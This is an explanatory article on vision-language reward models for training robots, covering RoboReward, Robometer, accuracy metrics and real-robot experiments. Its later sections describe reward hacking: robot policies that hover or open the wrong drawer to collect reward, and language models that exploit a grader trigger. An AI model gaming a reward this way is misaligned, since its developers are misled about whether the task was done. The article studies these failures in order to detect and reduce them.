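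The second method keeps the instruction and cuts the video short at fixed points. Suppose a ten-second demonstration shows a robot putting a mug on a shelf next to a bowl. The two methods could produce these examples:

| Instruction | Video | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Put the mug on the shelf | Complete | 5 |
| Put the mug on the shelf with its handle facing left (it faces right) | Complete | 4 |
| Put the mug inside the bowl on the shelf | Complete | 3 |
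| Put the mug in the sink | Complete | 2 |
| Wipe the table with the sponge | Complete | 1 |
| Put the mug on the shelf | First 3 seconds: the gripper has reached the mug | 1 |
| Put the mug on the shelf | First 6 seconds: the mug is in the air | 2 |
| Put the mug on the shelf | First 9 seconds: the mug is on the shelf, still in the gripper | 4 |

The first five examples share the same images, so the model can get the scores right only by using the instruction. In the clipped examples, it has to use the video. The last score follows the prompt, which lists letting go of the object as a possible minor requirement. A user who wants the mug released might prefer a lower score.

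A filter then removes examples whose score doesn't match the video. For example, if the operator finished after 7 seconds, a 9-second clip would show a success, so any score below 5 would be wrong. The filter also rejects instructions that misname an object and videos too unclear to judge. But it uses GPT-5 mini, the same model that described the video, so it probably misses some perception errors, and people checked only the test examples.

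The result is 45,072 training examples. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of the open model Qwen3-VL on them, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. To find out which data mattered, they retrained the smaller version without some of the negatives and measured how many points its scores were off on average:

| Training data | Error on all test examples | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
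| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| No clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| No clipped videos or new instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the failures in RoboArena, which all come from one type of robot, are not enough to train a general reward model. That is plausible, but adding artificial failures to the training data produced a large improvement only on a test set whose failures were generated by the same process. It made almost no difference on RoboArena, where the failures are natural. The experiment therefore shows that artificial failures teach the model to recognise mismatched instructions and unfinished tasks, but not that they help it recognise natural failures such as a dropped mug.

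### Robometer: learning from pairs

Robometer came out in March 2026, and Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues presented it at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July. It learns from real failures without needing progress labels for them. During training, it receives two videos and learns which one better fulfils the instruction. Nobody has to decide whether to label the attempt in which the mug falls 0 or 0.3, only that the demonstration is better.

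The training set contains 1,059,370 trajectories from 21 types of robot and from people. This count includes separate camera views and short segments of longer tasks. About 140,000 trajectories (13%) come from datasets collected for their failures or for their mix of outcomes. Most of these are simulated, and only about 38,000 (3.6% of the whole set) come from real robots.

Comparisons also make it possible to use data with unreliable timing. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues use a dataset of 108,118 household trajectories only for comparisons, because the recordings stop at very different times after the task is finished and t/T would be a misleading measure of progress. Some outcome labels were unreliable too. In one dataset where a VLM had labelled the robot's attempts, they used another VLM to help remove 45% of the trajectories.

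Robometer is based on the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL and takes eight frames from each video, so that it can't use length as a sign of quality. After every frame of the first video, the developers insert a progress token, an extra input used only to collect information for the score. The model can use only earlier inputs when it processes a token, so the score for frame 5 depends on the instruction and frames 1 to 5. Small networks turn the model's output at each progress token into a progress estimate and a success probability. A preference token after both videos is used in the same way to compare them.

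Training minimises the sum of three losses:

L = L_pref + L_prog + L_succ

The preference loss uses the comparison's output z, with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) as the probability that the first video is better:

L_pref = −log σ(z) if the first video is better, and −log(1 − σ(z)) if the second is

If the first video is better, z = 0 gives a loss of 0.69 and z = 2 gives 0.13.

For progress, the model divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins and predicts a probability p̂_{t,i} for each bin i at frame t:

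L_prog = −(1/T) Σ_t Σ_i q_{t,i} log p̂_{t,i}

The target q_{t,i} splits the label t/T between the two nearest bins, so a label halfway between two bin centres puts half the probability on each. The reported progress is the mean of the predicted distribution. Bins let the model represent a grasp that might come early in one demonstration and late in another.

The success loss has the label s_t = 1 for a completed task and 0 before that:

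L_succ = −(1/T) Σ_t w_t [ s_t log ŝ_t + (1 − s_t) log(1 − ŝ_t) ]

Here ŝ_t is the predicted success probability. The weights w_t prevent the many unfinished frames from outweighing the few finished ones. Training skips frames just before completion because it is often unclear whether they already show success.

A 70-step demonstration of the mug task can appear in three kinds of pair, always with the instruction to put the mug on the shelf:

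| Kind of pair | Better video | Worse video | Progress labels for the worse video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different quality | The demonstration | An attempt in which the mug falls | None |
| Different task | The demonstration | A robot opening a drawer | 0 in every frame |
| Rewound | The demonstration | The demonstration up to step 56, then backwards to step 28 | Rising to 0.8, then falling to 0.4 |

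The demonstration's own labels rise to 1. The order of the two videos varies, and only the first has progress tokens, so the model learns progress from one video at a time. Using the drawer video as a failure resembles RoboReward's new instructions. This approach needs no language model, but it rarely produces near misses.

After training, the second video is optional. The released Robometer model takes one video and an instruction and returns progress and success scores for each frame. The preference loss still affects these scores because the progress, success and preference outputs share the same network.

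### What preferences and failures add

To measure the effect of each part, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained versions of Robometer without preferences or failures and tested them on robots and scenes that were not in the training data. The ranking score in the table (Kendall's τ) is the share of pairs of attempts that the model's final scores rank correctly, minus the share they rank incorrectly. With no ties, a score of 0.64 means that 82% of pairs are in the right order.

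| Training | Correlation with time in successful videos | Ranking score | Average gap between final scores of successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress and preferences, no failures | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Everything | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

With progress alone, the model followed successful videos almost perfectly but gave failures nearly the same final score as successes. This is expected when all the training videos end at 1. Correlation with time is about equally high in all three rows, so it is a poor measure of a reward model.

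Preferences helped even without recorded failures, because rewound videos and videos of other tasks can serve as the worse video in each pair. Adding real and simulated failures improved the ranking further. In a separate experiment, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues removed one kind of pair at a time. The ranking score fell from 0.64 to 0.48 without rewound videos, to 0.56 without videos of other tasks, and to 0.59 without failed or poor attempts. Rewound videos were therefore the most useful of the three, even though their physics is unrealistic.

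How the model compares videos also matters. With a Bradley–Terry loss, which scores each video separately and then compares the scores, the ranking score was only 0.33. The researchers suggest that the model learns more when it compares the two videos directly. The pre-trained VLM was also essential. An enlarged version of ReWiND's network, trained with the same progress and preference losses, had a ranking score of 0.01, no better than chance.

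Robometer has difficulty with long tasks when the instruction is short. For "make coffee", its progress estimate stalled or even fell while the robot was working correctly. The estimate rose steadily once the instruction described the steps, such as inserting the pod and closing the lid. A person or another model therefore has to write out steps that people would take for granted.

### Judging smaller changes

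Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues describe two other recent models that predict changes in progress. VLAC, from 2025, is a VLA that also acts as a critic. It takes two frames and outputs the change in progress between them, from −1 to 1, so it doesn't need to estimate how far along the whole task is. Robo-Dopamine, from December 2025, adds up many such changes into a dense reward. It is designed for precise manipulation and can use several camera views and an image of the goal, but for each new task someone has to provide that image and one demonstration for fine-tuning.

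In *Large Reward Models* (March 2026), Wu, Yuan and colleagues trained three separate models to judge which of two frames is closer to the goal, how much of the task is complete, and whether it is finished. They took all the labels from the timelines of successful or demonstration videos from 24 sources, with progress divided into eleven levels from 0 to 1. When the three models were compared as rewards for the same policy, the progress model worked best.

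The progress labels were hard to predict, however. The trained model's estimates were off by 0.30 on average, compared with 0.38 for the original VLM. Always answering 0.5 would be off by only 0.27 if the test frames are spread evenly over the eleven levels. A constant answer would be useless as a reward, so average error is a poor guide to how useful the estimates are as rewards. Still, the result suggests that one or two images often contain too little information to determine how much of a demonstration has passed.

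Small errors are the subject of *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues, 2026), published in June. A gripper that is one millimetre out of place can look almost perfect and still miss the object. To teach a VLM such differences, Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues run the same policy several times from the same starting position, until they have both successes and failures. They then make two kinds of training pair:

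- Two frames from one successful attempt, 4 to 16 steps apart, with the later frame labelled as better.
- Two frames from the same time step of a success and a failure, with the successful attempt's frame labelled as better.

Pairing attempts that start from the same position makes the differences between them more likely to reflect the robot's actions than the arrangement of the objects. People need to label only whether each attempt succeeded. In a simulated kitchen, 30 starting positions gave about 21,000 pairs per task. A critic trained only on successes was 26% less accurate at comparing successes with failures.

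Some labels for the second kind of pair are wrong. At the first step, both frames show the same scene, so neither is better. A failed attempt may even be ahead at first, for instance if the robot reaches the mug sooner and then knocks it over. The critic still chose the better frame in over 90% of test pairs, but the simulated test pairs used the same labelling rule.

These negatives show the robot's real mistakes, which relabelled, clipped and rewound demonstrations cannot. They have to come from the policy that the critic will evaluate, so if that policy keeps learning, it will make different mistakes and the developers will probably have to collect new pairs.

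## How accurate visual rewards are and what policies they train

A developer can test a reward model without running a robot, by comparing its scores for recorded attempts with people's scores. This takes much less work than training a policy, but it helps only if reward models that score recordings accurately also produce good policies when used for training.

### Four measures of accuracy

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between the predicted score r̂ and the correct score r over N attempts:

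MAE = (1/N) Σ |r̂_i − r_i|

On a scale from 1 to 5, a mean absolute error (MAE) of 0.7 means that the model's scores are off by 0.7 points on average. MAE ignores the direction of an error, so scoring a success as 4 counts the same as scoring a near miss as 5, although the second error can teach a robot to stop just short of success.

Value-order correlation, described earlier, measures whether the predicted progress rises with time in successful videos, so it contains no information about failures.

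Kendall's τ and AUROC measure how well a model ranks different attempts, using only the order of its scores. A tie adds nothing to τ and counts as half a correct pair in AUROC.

Suppose five attempts at the mug task deserve the grades 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. In the fourth, the arm holds the mug on the shelf without letting go, and only the fifth is a success. Four invented models score them as follows:

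| Model | Final scores | MAE | τ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timid | 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8 | 1.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Constant | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Clock | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Lenient | 1, 2, 3, 5, 5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.88 |

The constant model provides no information, yet it has a lower MAE than the timid model, which ranks every attempt correctly. The clock model raises its score steadily during every video, so its value-order correlation is a perfect 1. The lenient model does well on all three measures in the table, but a robot trained on its scores would earn full reward even if it never let go of the mug.

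These metrics also disagree for real models. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL, the VLM underlying Robometer, on RoboFAC, a dataset of mostly failed attempts. The fine-tuned model had a value-order correlation of 0.73 but a τ of only 0.10, and its final scores averaged 0.008 higher for successes than for failures, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without training on RoboFAC, Robometer had a lower value-order correlation (0.65) but a much higher τ (0.44).

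### RoboRewardBench

Lee and colleagues used MAE to compare 22 models on RoboRewardBench, a set of 2,831 scored episodes. Its robots also appear in RoboReward's training data, but its task descriptions don't. One person checked each example and discarded it if the score didn't fit the video. These are some of the results, from January 2026:

| Rank | Model | MAE overall | MAE on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|---|
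| 1 | RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| 2 | GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| 4 | RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| 7 | Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| 11 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| 16 | Qwen3-VL 4B | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| 22 | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

The ranking predates models such as GPT-6 Astra, so it is out of date as a guide to the best available judge. It still shows what fine-tuning adds and how much accuracy varies. If all five grades were equally common, always answering 3 would give an MAE of 1.2, which is better than four of the 22 models.

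The overall figure is an equally weighted average over 23 subsets, so 19 episodes from a wheelchair-mounted arm count as much as the 1,000 episodes from RoboArena. If every episode counts equally, RoboReward 8B has an error of about 0.70 and GPT-5 mini about 0.76, and the gap more than doubles.

Accuracy varies far more between subsets than between the leading models. RoboReward 8B has an error of 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place tasks and 1.39 on a set in which two arms handle a towel. On a set of household tasks such as making coffee, its error is 1.20, which ranks 17th out of 22. The unmodified Qwen3-VL 8B had an error of 0.70 there, so fine-tuning made the model worse on these tasks. Fine-tuning also raised the smaller version's error from 0.60 to 1.93. RoboReward's training data included only 167 examples from this source. A developer who chose a reward model by its overall rank could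 end up with one that is inaccurate for their robot.

GPT-5 mini may have placed second partly because it helped create and filter the examples. The people who checked the test examples also saw its explanation of each score, which may have made them more likely to agree. On RoboArena, where the original scores came from people grading natural attempts, GPT-5 mini was no better than the unmodified Qwen3-VL 8B. RoboReward 8B's advantage over Qwen3-VL 8B was also smaller there, at 0.08 compared with 0.23 overall. RoboReward 8B still had the lowest error of any model there, so the benefit of fine-tuning doesn't come only from a shared labelling process.

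### How well the models rank attempts

Liang and colleagues tested reward models on new recordings from three universities, including robots and scenes that none of the models had seen in training. The recordings contain successful, suboptimal and failed attempts at each task.

| Model | Value-order correlation | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| VLAC | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| GVL, using GPT-5 mini | 0.21 | 0.19 |
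| TOPReward | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| ReWiND, retrained on Robometer's data | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Robometer, trained only on RoboReward's data | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 |

(The paper's text gives Robometer's τ as 0.66, but its results table and appendix both have 0.64.)

Liang and colleagues trained a version of Robometer on RoboReward's data, using a VLM of the same size as RoboReward 4B. It reached a τ of 0.55, compared with 0.50 for RoboReward 4B, so the training method accounts for part of Robometer's lead. Training on their own larger dataset raised τ to 0.64, but the version trained on the smaller dataset ranked attempts better on both two-armed robots in the test.

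Some of the other models were at a disadvantage. Robo-Dopamine normally receives an image of the goal, but Liang and colleagues left it out to give all the models the same inputs. RoboReward gives only whole-number grades, so it produces more ties between attempts, and a tie can't raise τ even when the two attempts differ in quality.

Models also rank differently on the two benchmarks. RoboReward 8B has a much lower MAE than the 4B version on RoboRewardBench but a slightly lower τ here. GPT-5 mini came second on RoboRewardBench but did poorly here, although GVL's shuffled frames make the task different from grading a whole video. Liang and colleagues attribute the stronger results of larger models on RoboRewardBench to its five-grade scale and focus on the end of the attempt. On that benchmark, the Robometer version trained only on RoboReward's data had an MAE of 0.75, better than RoboReward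 4B but worse than the 8B version and GPT-5 mini.

Robometer did worse in the tests by other groups described earlier. TOPReward's combined score separated successes from failures slightly better than Robometer did, and ordinary VLMs were much more accurate than Robometer in Chen's test of RoboJev. No reward model clearly leads across all the tests. They use different recordings, and Chen's measured yes-or-no answers, which depend on a threshold.

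Identifying which of two videos shows the right task is much easier than judging which of two attempts at that task is better. When Liang and colleagues gave Robometer an instruction and two videos, it ranked the video of the right task higher in 97.6% of comparisons. When both videos showed the right task, it ranked the better attempt higher in 82.5%.

Failure detection is a more practical test. Liang and colleagues used 100 attempts at seven tasks, 70 of them failures, and treated progress scores that fell or stalled as signs of failure. Averaged over the tasks, Robometer detected 77% of the failures and recognised 70% of the successes, while RoboReward 4B detected 69% and recognised 63%. GPT-5 mini recognised every success but detected only 20% of the failures, so a robot rewarded according to its output would have received credit for most failed attempts.

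### Training real robots

Lee and colleagues trained a WidowX, a small robot arm, with rewards from three sources. They used DSRL to steer a diffusion policy that had learned from demonstrations but had never seen these two scenes. One task was to move a toy monkey onto a towel and the other was to pull out a drawer. Training lasted 6,000 steps per task, with at most 70 steps per attempt. A person gave 1 for success and 0 for failure, while the two models graded each finished attempt from 1 to 5. Each result below comes from 20 trials:

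| Source of the reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

With RoboReward's rewards, the robot succeeded 10 times on the monkey task and 16 times on the drawer task, compared with 2 and 9 times with Gemini's. Under Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare small counts, differences this large would arise by chance about 1% and 5% of the time, respectively. A person's rewards led to 15 and 18 successes, but the differences from RoboReward are too small to rule out chance. The experiment therefore shows that a VLM can provide a useful reward on a real robot, but it gives only a rough idea of how much worse that reward is than a person's.

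Some of Gemini's errors were easy for a person to notice. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. When Lee and colleagues prompted it to describe the video of the first attempt, its description included the gripper closing around the handle and dragging the box, although the video doesn't clearly show either. They suggest that the model fills in a typical sequence of events from partial evidence.

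Liang and colleagues used DSRL to steer π0 on a different arm, a Franka, in a cluttered scene. The robot had to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on the table. The reward model also decided when an attempt had succeeded, so people only had to reset the scene. After 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes, the success rate had risen from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward 4B, again over 20 trials each.

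The difference between 17 and 11 successes could still be due to chance, with a probability of about 8%, but the models' rewards during training also favor Robometer. Liang and colleagues found that 45 of the 51 successes reported by RoboReward were false, often because the robot had moved the wrong object. Robometer reported 18 successes, all of them real. The policy trained with RoboReward still improved, possibly because it also received RoboReward's graded scores at every step, some of which may have been informative.

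In a longer task, the robot had to put a toy corn cob in a pot and then put the lid on. The success rate rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The starting policy often dropped the corn next to the pot. RoboReward tended to score this as a success, so the robot moved on to the lid and never learned to correct the first step.

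These experiments don't compare the two models at their best. RoboReward is designed to grade finished attempts, but Liang and colleagues also used it to score every step and to end attempts automatically. They chose the 4B version because it had ranked attempts best of the alternatives, but the 8B version makes smaller errors on RoboRewardBench and might have trained a better policy.

Robometer's rewards also helped train policies from recorded data. Liang and colleagues combined expert demonstrations with failed attempts and trained policies on them using implicit Q-learning, an algorithm that needs no new practice. On two tasks for a robot absent from Robometer's training data, these policies succeeded on average 2.4 times as often as those trained with the best alternative. RoboReward did about as well as a sparse reward. They also used Robometer to rank candidate attempts generated by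 the world model DreamZero, which raised the success rate from 20% to 70%. A visual reward can therefore guide planning too, if the world model produces images that the reward model can score.

To repeat the online experiments, a developer needs both outputs of Liang and colleagues' Robometer, the progress estimate as a reward and the success probability to decide when to end each attempt. The version in LeRobot, Hugging Face's robotics library, returns the progress estimate by default and has a separate setting for the success probability.

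### Does a more accurate reward train a better policy?

The best evidence that more accurate rewards train better policies comes from simulation. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a VLM to predict the five progress grades and saved copies of varying accuracy at different stages of training. They measured each copy's MAE on new attempts, then used each copy to train policies on three manipulation tasks. Accuracy and policy performance had a correlation of 0.83, so differences in accuracy account for about 69% of the variation in performance.

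More accurate reward models also gave better training results in other experiments. On the WidowX, the model with the lower MAE trained the better policy on both tasks, though two models are too few to establish a pattern. Liang and colleagues trained policies from scratch on two simulated tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave, with five repetitions for each reward model. Policies learned fastest with the version of Robometer that had the highest τ, and needed a quarter to a half as much practice as with a sparse reward.

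The format of a reward matters as well as its accuracy. As described in the first section, learned progress scores trained better policies than learned yes-or-no scores. But on the WidowX, a person's yes-or-no labels led to the highest success rates, so progress isn't a better reward in itself. MAE can't show the advantage of learned progress scores, because an error of 0.2 means something different on a yes-or-no scale than on a five-point scale.

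The correlation of 0.83 also comes from favourable conditions. All the reward models were copies of one network, and Lee and colleagues tested them on attempts similar to those in their training data. DSRL then kept the policies close to the demonstrated movements. A policy with more freedom can reach situations that rarely appear in the test data.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) analyse this problem mathematically in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They measure how well the trained policy does by its regret, which is the best achievable return minus the policy's actual return, both under the true reward. A reward model has an "error-regret mismatch" if its average error is low but the policy trained on it has high regret. This happens mainly because training changes which situations the policy encounters.

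For a simple case, suppose a test set of 1,000 attempts contains a single one in which the arm ends up holding the mug above the shelf. The true reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A reward model scores 999 attempts correctly and gives the hovering arm a 1, so its average error is only 0.001. Now compare two policies:

| Policy | Average learned reward | True success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to place the mug, and manages it 90% of the time | 0.90 | 90% |
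| Tries to hover above the shelf, and manages it 99% of the time | 0.99 | 0% |

The best policy under the learned reward hovers and never succeeds. Its regret is 0.9, although the reward model classified 99.9% of the test attempts correctly.

Fluri and colleagues prove that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error, some data distributions still allow high regret. The mug example shows why both are true. If hovering makes up a share p of the data and the average error is ε, the error on hovering can be at most ε/p. With p = 0.001 and ε = 0.0001, the model can give hovering a reward of at most 0.1, so placing the mug still gets a higher reward. But if only one attempt in 100,000 shows hovering, the same ε allows the model to give it the full reward. The accuracy a developer needs therefore depends on how often the test data includes the behaviour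 a policy might adopt.

Keeping the new policy close to the old one reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist with such regularisation. Suppose the old policy tries to place the mug in 99% of attempts and hovers in 1%. Under the KL formula from earlier, β = 0.1 raises the share of hovering to only 2.4%, while β = 0.01 raises it to 99%. The stronger penalty (β = 0.1) limits real improvements of the same size equally, because the formula uses the reward whether or not it is correct.

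The theory and the correlation are compatible, because the theory describes what can go wrong in the worst case and the correlation describes what usually happened in one setting. Together they suggest testing a reward model on attempts by the policy that is learning from it. Liang and colleagues did this when they counted false successes during training, and the counts showed a much larger difference between Robometer and RoboReward than τ did.

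A reward trained alongside one policy can also fail when it is reused to train a new policy from scratch, as McKinney, Duan and colleagues found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. A likely reason is that the reward learned to judge only the situations the first policy passed through. This is a concern for methods such as VICE and RL-VLM-F, which update the reward as the robot practises. A good result with the original policy doesn't show that the finished reward captures the task.

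### The same attempt in different words

Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning should not change the reward, but benchmarks usually score each example with only one wording. In 2026, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues tested whether the wording matters using their benchmark RoboRMBench, which contains 2,390 real-robot attempts with correct progress labels and 21,673 verified paraphrases, about nine per attempt. Some paraphrases replace words, some change the sentence structure, and others switch between describing the action and describing the goal.

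Jeung and colleagues found that current VLM reward models often fail this test. A paraphrase can substantially change the predicted progress, and can even change the prediction for the same attempt from failure to success. An accuracy figure based on one wording may therefore be partly due to luck.

Errors caused by wording partly average out during training if the robot's instructions vary, but a robot that practises a single task usually gets the same sentence every time. Suppose a model scores an arm holding a mug above a shelf at 0.5 for "put the mug on the shelf" and 0.95 for "the mug should be on the shelf", and scores a placed mug at 0.9 for both. The robot can learn to let go with the first sentence, but it gets a higher reward for holding on with the second. Testing several wordings on recorded attempts would reveal this problem before training, and averaging the scores over several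 wordings would make the reward less dependent on any one of them.

Other kinds of judges have the same weakness. *GridWM-Judge*, a benchmark for VLMs that judge agents in simple grid worlds, reports that harmless changes in the wording, the order of the evidence or the graphics can alter their verdicts. For text reward models, *reWordBench* (2025) found that changing only the format of answers to math problems could lower ranking accuracy from over 95% to 73%. It also found that penalizing reward models during training for scoring an input and its paraphrase differently made them more robust to paraphrases and to other kinds of changes that they had not seen in training.

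This remedy needs care in robotics, because a small change in wording can also change the task. "Put the mug to the left of the bowl" and "put the mug to the right of the bowl" differ by one word and need opposite scores. RoboReward's altered instructions train a model to notice such differences, but they might also make it more sensitive to style. The instructions written by a language model never earn a 5, so a network could learn to associate their phrasing with failure. This should be less likely because Lee and colleagues prompted the language model to match the original style, and because the clipped videos pair original instructions with low scores. Adding reworded instructions that still deserve a 5 would weaken the association further.

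## How policies exploit a visual reward

A reward model that scores recordings accurately can still give wrong scores once a policy is trained to maximise them. With a visual reward, reward hacking (raising the reward through unwanted behaviour) usually means reaching situations that the model wrongly scores as success or progress. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring actions more likely whatever the reason for the score, so this happens without any intent.

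Suppose a robot has practised putting a mug on a shelf for hours and still fails. Reward hacking is only one possible explanation:

| Explanation | Learned reward during training | True success during training | Result of training on the ground-truth reward instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Rises | Stays low, or rises alongside unwanted behaviour | The robot learns the task |
| Random scoring errors | Rises slowly | Rises slowly | The robot learns the task faster |
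| Poor exploration | Stays low | Stays low | The robot still fails |
| Ambiguous instruction | Rises | Depends on who judges | Depends on which reading the ground truth uses |

The test in the last column is the most informative because it changes only the reward. If the robot also fails with the ground-truth reward, a better reward model won't help. If people disagree about whether the robot failed, someone has to clarify the instruction first.

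*SOLE-R1* compared each policy's predicted success with its true success on 40 tasks, which robots learned from random initial movements without demonstrations. When GPT-5 or Gemini supplied the reward, most failed policies had high predicted success, which indicates reward hacking. SOLE-R1 is a VLM that describes what has changed in the video before it estimates progress. Policies that failed with its reward more often had low predicted success, so it detected the failures but gave too weak a signal to learn from. The researchers reviewed rollouts manually and attributed 42% of the failures with GPT-5 to the model detecting a success that had not happened, compared with 9% with SOLE-R1.

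A scoring error is easier to exploit when a policy can trigger it more reliably. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this by training language models with a grader that wrongly accepted answers containing the trigger "python". Training collapsed when the trigger always worked. When it worked 80% of the time, learning was much slower, and at 50% the model stopped exploiting it and learned almost normally. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such studies, similarly finds that false positives a policy can exploit make learning stall or collapse, while random errors mostly delay it.

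### A task the robot never solves

In the plainest case, the predicted reward rises during training, but the robot never succeeds. This happened in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, June 2026), which trained a simulated arm to fit a nut onto a peg. The only reward came from an unmodified VLM that judged whether the arm had succeeded. The VLM often reported success too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the nut.

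Their remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the VLM's instruction before training. It needs only three to ten demonstrations, in which a person has marked when the task is complete. It works as follows:

1. Each demonstration of T frames becomes T clips, all starting at the first frame and ending one frame later each time. Most clips show an unfinished task.
2. A second VLM receives a demonstration, the current instruction and examples of wrong judgements, and proposes a new instruction.
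3. The original VLM judges the clips with the new instruction. The new instruction replaces the old one if it improves the score below.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat 100 times.

The score is

(share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips accepted)

The small weight makes avoiding false positives far more important than recognising every success. But the search can then settle on an instruction that makes the VLM reject everything, since this scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore run the search ten times, with different starting points and two VLMs as the proposer, and keep the best instruction.

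In the task of putting a can in its place, the VLM accepted every finished clip and 26.1% of the unfinished ones when given the original instruction, for a score of about 0.75. With the best new instruction, it accepted 68.8% of the finished clips and none of the unfinished ones, for a score of about 1.007. The new instructions typically describe the objects' appearance and list exact conditions for success. One calls a blue stick red, apparently because the VLM sees it as red when the gripper is in the way.

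Policies trained with the new instructions also succeeded more often, by up to 40 percentage points on four simulated tasks compared with the original instructions. A real arm learning to put a lid on a pot did about as well with the new instruction as with a manually defined success criterion. After about 100 episodes, its success rate was 20 percentage points higher than with the original instruction.

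Gumbsch and colleagues found no false positives, but they tested on the same demonstrations they used to choose the instruction, which makes the result less reassuring. They acknowledge that the instruction could overfit if the visual conditions change. The unfinished clips also come from attempts that were going well, so they can't show whether the VLM would accept a nut on the wrong peg.

### Success and failure that rise together

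A rising success rate doesn't rule out reward hacking. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, published in October, studied wrong-object failures, in which a robot performs the instructed action on an object the instruction did not name. (This is a different group from the developers of HIL-SERL.)

In the drawer task, a simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. An attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the arm pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further and doesn't complete the task. The simulator measures the drawers' positions exactly, but the reward models receive only images and the instruction.

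Luo and colleagues started from a diffusion policy that had learned from demonstrations. It succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. They then fine-tuned it with PPO for 40 rounds of 126 attempts, using a different reward in each comparison, and tested the resulting policies on 512 starting conditions:

| Reward | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in wrong-object failures (percentage points) |
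|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published method, which combines progress and success | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Ground truth: how far the middle drawer is open | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 1.6-point increase with the ground-truth reward could be chance. Both outcomes increased in all five training runs with Robometer and all three with RoboReward. In a comparison of eight runs with each reward, Robometer led to 8.3 points more wrong-object failures than the ground truth, a difference that would almost never arise by chance (p = 0.0002). The task, starting policy and algorithm were the same, so the reward must be the cause.

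The effect also appeared on a real Franka arm. Luo and colleagues ran policies from three training runs per reward, all trained in simulation, for 40 trials each:

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the ground truth | 20.0% | 10.0% |

A developer who looked only at success would conclude that Robometer had worked. Robometer's accuracy would not raise suspicion either. On the starting policy's attempts, its AUROC for separating successes from failures was 0.850, but for separating successes from wrong-object failures it was only 0.539, barely better than guessing. The overall figure is an average weighted by the number of failures of each type. Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer and 352 were other failures, which Robometer recognised well:

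(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850

Robometer's scores reflected which action the instruction asked for, but not which drawer. When Luo and colleagues replaced "open the middle drawer" with "pick up the cup", the scores for all attempts fell to about 0.01. When they replaced it with "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher on average (0.75) than wrong-object failures (0.60). RoboReward's scores also failed to reflect which drawer the instruction named.

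This result is surprising because Robometer reported no false successes in the earlier dish-rack experiment. Telling a bowl from other objects may be easier than telling apart two drawers that differ only in position.

### Which outcomes grow

The reweighting formula from the section on reinforcement learning explains why both outcomes increase. It multiplies the probability of each attempt by exp(R/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The calculation below applies this to the drawer task, using Robometer's average score for each outcome and β = 0.5:

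| Outcome | Share before | Average score | exp(score/0.5) | Share × factor | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.619 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.478 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.985 | 47% |

Successes score higher than wrong-object failures, but both score so far above the other failures that both of their shares rise and the share of other failures falls. The actual policies ended at about 27%, 25% and 48%. The close match doesn't test the theory, because β = 0.5 was chosen for convenience.

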